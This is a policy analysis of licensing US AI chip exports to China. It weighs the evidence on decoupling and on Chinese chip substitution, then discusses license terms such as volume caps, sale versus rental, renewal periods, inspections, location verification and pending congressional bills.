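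*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version of the New York Fed study that found a $130 billion loss for American suppliers. It compared American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had restricted with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, over the three years before and after the restrictions. The affected suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unrestricted Chinese customers and began 60% to 68% fewer new ones. The suppliers seem to have feared that these customers would resell to the restricted companies or face controls next. The restricted companies replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries.

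Controls also push unrestricted Chinese companies toward substitutes, because American sellers back away from those companies. This effect would be stronger under a revocable license, because everyone would know in advance that the next control may come without notice.

How quickly China catches up also depends on how quickly American companies move ahead. In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, uses a model to argue that lost sales to China reduce American chipmakers' research budgets. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked for this effect in the accounts of 30 leading chip companies. Those affected by the October 2022 controls raised research spending by 68% over the next two years, compared with 27% for the others. This is weak evidence that the controls did no harm, because the affected companies were the ones selling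 into the AI boom and might have spent more without the controls. It does show that any harm was too small to stop their research spending from growing quickly.

### Denial, reversals or an older plan

The growth of Chinese AI chips could have three main explanations. Being denied American chips may have forced Chinese companies to find replacements. The companies may have learned from Washington's repeated reversals that they could not count on the supply of American chips, even when the chips were on sale. Or Beijing may have been carrying out a plan it would have pursued anyway.

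The earliest events support China's industrial plan as the explanation, since the chip fund, Made in China 2025 and the first Ascend chip all came before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. The plan doesn't explain why Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips in large numbers until 2025. Denial of foreign technology better explains those purchases and why Huawei moved to SMIC only after losing access to TSMC.

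Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of the H20 within weeks of its return in July 2025, and they did the same on a larger scale with the H200. If China were developing its own chips only because it had been denied American ones, the push should have eased when Washington reopened sales. It got stronger instead, so it must come from distrust of American supply, industrial policy, or both.

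The timing weakens the case that license reversals sped up China's chipmaking. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his earlier worries about domestic chipmaking had eased, two months before Washington blocked the H20. 3DTested cites JP Morgan's estimate that a Chinese AI chip needs about six months in the factory and two more for packaging and assembly. A chip started the day after the H20 notice in April 2025 would have been ready in December, so almost none of Huawei's 2025 output can be a response to the notice. The increase in 2026 could be, although much of it relies on stockpiled memory that dates from 2024.

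Evidence from software also suggests that Chinese developers respond more to being denied access than to general uncertainty. Jin and colleagues found that these developers turned to open models most sharply around the American decisions that directly restricted access to compute. But those decisions also made access less certain, so the study can't fully separate the two effects.

Beijing's refusal of chips that Washington was willing to sell is the most revealing evidence. McGuire thought the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, because China needed all the compute it could find. That was a good argument in December 2025, just after Trump had offered the H200. Beijing then restricted the H200 too. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but the tactic has deprived Chinese laboratories of most of a year of compute, and this explanation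 becomes less convincing with each month that passes.

Beijing left most of the licensed H200s outside the mainland. If its main fear had been that Washington would revoke the licenses, its best response would have been to import as many as possible while they were available, as Korean companies did with Japanese photoresist in 2019 and Huawei did with foreign memory. Beijing's choice fits industrial policy better than fear of a cutoff, because large stocks of Nvidia chips would have let Chinese companies put off rewriting their software for Huawei's. Fear of revocation could still explain why Beijing was willing to give up so much to make them switch now.

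Unlike their government, Chinese companies kept ordering Nvidia's chips whenever they could. Neither denial nor the reversals seem to have made them prefer Chinese chips. Beijing has had to push them toward domestic ones by limiting imports and setting rules for data centers, which it might not have dared to do if Huawei had nothing to sell.

Judging by the dates, the older plan best explains why China wanted its own AI chips, and denial best explains why Huawei's customers and factories adopted them when they did. The reversals probably made Beijing more determined in 2025, but there is little evidence that they had a separate effect. Nobody has estimated how many of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are due to the plan, denial or the reversals.

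China's ability to substitute its own chips for Nvidia's will depend mostly on memory and packaging. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960 will go on sale in 2027. McGuire expected it in the last quarter of 2027 and identified it as Huawei's first chip that would beat the H200 on paper. Peddie reports that Huawei has since moved the training version forward by three quarters. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, the H200 will soon be no better than the chips Chinese buyers can get at home, but licenses to import it will still give them more chips for as long as Huawei can't make enough.

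## Choosing the terms of a license

An official drafting a license to sell AI chips to a rival has to decide what to sell, how much, whether to sell or rent, for how long, and what would stop or restart the trade. Terms that suit one goal can defeat another, so the official first needs to know whether the government wants denial, delay, dependence or a concession.

### Which chips, and how many

A fixed performance limit, such as the one in the January 2026 rule, is easy to administer but goes out of date. A limit set to trail the best American chips by a fixed period commits Washington to licensing better chips every year. Both kinds need a review date, and the yearly review that Goodman and colleagues recommended for computers would also suit chips. The limit is too low if buyers stop applying because a Chinese chip is as good, or if they order huge numbers of a weaker chip that needs no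 license. For a sender that wants delay, the limit is too high if the licensed chips train models that match the best American ones.

The type of chip matters as well as its generation. A government that wants to slow the development of new Chinese models while keeping Chinese companies on American hardware would license chips like the H20, which are better at running models than at training them. Beijing has preferred chips that are better at training, so it will probably turn down the ones that suit Washington best.

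The January rule's cap on volume rises with American demand. A sender that cares about total compute could instead cap exports at a fixed share of the new compute sold worldwide, however fast the industry grows. If the world's compute grows from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents during 2026, a cap of 1% of the growth would allow 300,000 H200s. But BIS would have to work from a forecast, because nobody knows the year's total until the year is over.

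The rule sets no limit per buyer, and BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent alone. Such a limit would keep any one laboratory from assembling a very large cluster. It would also spread the chips over more companies, each of which BIS would have to check. Buyers could get around the limit through subsidiaries or by pooling their chips, so BIS would need to count chips by ultimate parent company and treat connected sites as one, as it does for rented chips. Licensed chips on sale from resellers would be the clearest sign of a leak, and BIS could trace them if it recorded every serial number before export.

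### Sale or rental

In a hypothetical example, a Chinese company could buy 10,000 H200s that all arrive on the first day, or rent the same number in a data center run by an American company, on a contract it renews each year. If a chip works for five years, the purchase provides 600,000 chip-months of computing.

| Washington revokes after | Chips kept after a sale | Computing still to come after a sale | Chips kept after a rental | Computing already used, either way |
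|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10,000 | 540,000 chip-months | 0 | 60,000 chip-months |
| 12 months | 10,000 | 480,000 chip-months | 0 | 120,000 chip-months |
| 24 months | 10,000 | 360,000 chip-months | 0 | 240,000 chip-months |

The rental column assumes that Washington cuts off access as soon as it revokes the license. If it instead lets the current contract run out, the company gets another 60,000 chip-months after a revocation at six months, but nothing more after one at 12 or 24 months, because those are renewal dates. Spreading the sale over two years in equal monthly deliveries gives a middle result. The company has 2,500 chips after six months, 5,000 after a year and all 10,000 after two.

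The main objection to rental is that rented chips still train models, as the last column shows. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H200s. That is roughly 3,800 chip-months, so six months of rental would be enough for about 16 such runs and two years for about 63. Revoking the license would not take back any of the resulting models. Rental therefore suits a sender that wants leverage but not one that wants denial, unless that sender expects to revoke early.

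Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips could make rental less useful for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside it. A group could still answer users, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build such groups with minor changes to existing technology, though somebody would have to inspect the site to make sure nobody had added faster cables.

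Renting out chips also lets a supplier see more of how they are used than selling them does. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long and over what network, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable for oversight now. Ansari also reports that software trained on this kind of data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The customers in that test were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are. Such detection is important because the November 2026 rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. A company like ByteDance could rent chips for recommendations and then train a language model on them.

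BIS has more control when an American cloud company runs the data center, because the company has to obey an order to cut off a customer. With an operator in Malaysia, BIS can only threaten to withhold the next chips. Sellers can keep more control by contract. Nvidia now asks neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) for lists of their customers, according to a report in The Information cited in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia can also take chips back if a neocloud's data center falls behind schedule. A license could require a similar right to reclaim chips after a breach, although that right would be hard for a seller to enforce inside China.

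Buyers have good reason to prefer owning chips to renting them. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 H200s costs about $175 million a year. Buying them at $30,000 to $38,000 each costs $300 million to $380 million, which is about two years of rent. Chinese companies nevertheless rented roughly a million H100-equivalents abroad, mostly chips they could not legally buy. An exporting country that offers the same chip for both sale and rental should expect few customers to rent.

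### How long a license should last

If a license lasts less than the usual four years, the exporting country can end the trade by declining to renew it, without accusing the buyer of anything. Regular renewals also give the buyer a reason to keep showing that it has complied. But a buyer that may lose its supply every few months has a strong reason to look for another source, as the United States did after China reportedly issued six-month rare earth licenses in 2025.

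Washington has also set a term too short for a company to plan a data center around. As part of the 2025 truce with Beijing, it suspended its affiliates rule for one year, until November 9, 2026. On that day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register and moved the end date to January 10, 2027, a two-month extension that may have suited negotiators.

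A one-year term would work better if BIS promised to renew the license when the buyer had met listed conditions, and to give 90 days' notice if it would not renew. But the notice period would also give the buyer more computing time. In the rental example, 90 days provides 30,000 more chip-months, enough for about eight V3 runs. If buyers rush their orders before each renewal, as Korean companies did with Japanese photoresist, they do not believe the promise.

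### Conditions that somebody can check

A good license condition is one that a Chinese company can meet without defying its own government and that an American official can check without relying on the company's word. An inventory of chips by serial number meets both criteria if inspectors can visit. A promise that the military will never use the chips, which the January rule requires, meets neither, because Chinese officials could override it and inspectors can't see what a chip is calculating.

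Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips in a data center and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The inspectors would need access to the site, and in the 1990s China took years to agree to inspections of American computers. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors also have to visit without much warning, because an operator that knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand.

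Remote location checks are a partial substitute. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number that no other chip has. The server measures how long the round trip takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. However, someone who extracted the key could have a device near the server answer for a chip on the other side of the world, which is why Scher and Thiergart think these checks need more secure chips.

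Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does something similar. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 data center chips and that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Nvidia announced the requirement on November 30, 2026, without a start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

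That is accurate enough to show that a chip licensed for Malaysia has turned up in Shenzhen. It helps much less with a chip licensed for China, where the worry is that the chip will move from a cloud company to a military laboratory, possibly in the same city. A location check also can't detect a military user who accesses the chip remotely.

None of this lets Washington turn off chips already sold, so revoking a license for H200s sold in 2026 would stop only future deliveries. Turning off a chip would require something like the off-switches Ansari describes, which give the chip a computing allowance that runs down with use and stop it if the sender doesn't renew the allowance. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's basic software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies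 would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and four more years to spread it widely. If they started at the end of 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about adding a separate secure processor to existing chips, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years.

Beijing may refuse chips that can be controlled remotely. Its regulator raised this objection to the H20 in 2025, though a wish to protect Huawei's market may have mattered as much. Chinese companies have been willing to depend on hardware that somebody else can switch off, since they have rented it abroad on a large scale. So China would probably accept remote control more readily for chips rented abroad than for chips installed in China.

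### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Three bills that would change these choices were close to passing in early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress has passed for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed the same news from Politico. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

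The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere illegal. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, gives the department a year to do so. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the department may choose among several methods, including remote location checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, objects that a year is too long and that periodic audits need not be unannounced. The second objection is sound, and the department could meet it in its own regulation without waiting for Congress.

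The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing from them, though Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds makes his account more believable.

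The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. If it passed in December 2026, the ban would last until at least mid-2028. The act would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking equipment.

These provisions would make Washington's threats more believable but its offers less believable. BIS could no longer promise Blackwell chips in return for a concession, because only Congress could end the ban early. An official negotiating over H200s would have to warn the other side that Congress might block the license after the two governments had agreed. But two presidents couldn't end a ban written into law in a single meeting, so Chinese companies would know which rules applied for at least 18 months. Beijing denounced the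 bills when they were added to the defense package in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### When to suspend and when to restore

BIS can revoke a license at will, but it is more likely to get a concession, or even reliable compliance, if it publishes its reasons for suspending a license and what the buyer must do to get it back. The contrast between ZTE, which had such terms, and Huawei, which had none, supports this.

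Useful triggers for suspending a license are events that both sides can recognize, such as chips missing at an inspection or being used by a company the buyer never disclosed. If chips are missing, BIS could stop deliveries immediately and resume them within 30 days after the buyer accounts for the chips or pays a penalty. If Washington also plans to suspend licenses for political reasons, such as Chinese limits on magnet exports, it should announce those triggers too, so that a cloud company can at least tell which risks it can control.

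Stated triggers show the buyer how far it can go without consequences, and they may reveal what American intelligence can detect. They also limit how the government can respond to a crisis nobody foresaw. BIS could keep its general power for emergencies but let any suspension for an unlisted reason lapse after 60 days unless the president confirmed it.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), the text of the November rule, warns more vaguely that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or other penalties. To avoid these penalties, Malaysia's government would need to know what counts as tolerating evasion. Triggers for suspending a license have failed if BIS finds breaches and suspends nobody, or if a suspended buyer doesn't try to return.

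### Bringing in allied suppliers

The United States can suspend H200 sales alone, but it needs allies to restrict the machines and memory that China would use to make a replacement. Under the MATCH Act, partner governments would have 150 days to align their controls on equipment from companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. During negotiations, Congress softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so ASML would need American permission instead, according to Faisal.

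Coordinating with allies makes a cutoff last longer, but the allies bear much of the cost. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. A Dutch official might ask why ASML should give up that business while Washington licenses Nvidia to sell hundreds of thousands of chips there. Chatham House says that frequent changes in American policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. It recommends shared controls at several levels, including limits on cloud access to advanced AI systems, because a buyer would find it harder to get around all of them.

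Agreements with allies also slow bargaining. If Washington lifts a restriction within weeks to settle a trade dispute, as it did with chip design software in 2025, governments that copied the restriction look foolish. It would be safer to ask allies to join only the controls that Washington doesn't intend to trade away. Coordination is failing when allied companies ask their governments for exemptions, or when Chinese orders move to suppliers outside the agreement.

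### Whether the buyer believes the sender

A threat to revoke works only if complying makes revocation less likely, and American politics has been narrowing that difference from both sides.

The government's share of sales is one reason to doubt that it would revoke licenses, mainly because a president who has presented the payment as a success would find it awkward to give up. The money itself is a weak reason to keep selling. If sellers delivered all 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 at $30,000 each, a 25% payment would bring in about $6.6 billion, little more than 0.1% of the federal government's yearly revenue.

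Company lobbying works in the same direction. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got an earlier chip measure removed from the defense bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that in September 2026 both companies were again asking the administration to remove or soften the new provisions. The scandal around Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated as chief executive in late November, has weakened that influence. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quoted lawmakers who thought the scandal made the bills more likely to pass. On November 30 Nvidia said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, reminded Huang how hard the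 company had fought his earlier bill.

Policy reversals and pressure from Congress raise the chance that even a compliant buyer will lose access. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, but formally withdrew it only in November 2026. Democratic senators held a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in September 2026, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes them pressing the president over chip controls. A Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that its license depends more on politics in Washington than on its own conduct.

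An official can write license terms that depend less on American politics. One option is to turn the 25% payment into a deposit. On 10,000 H200s at $30,000 each, the buyer would put $75 million in escrow, as ZTE did with $400 million in 2018, and get it back in yearly installments as long as inspectors found the chips in place. The deposit would give Washington something to withhold after the last chip had arrived, which an outright sale otherwise does not. But Washington would collect less revenue, and a neutral party would have to hold the money and judge breaches, because a government that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to find breaches.
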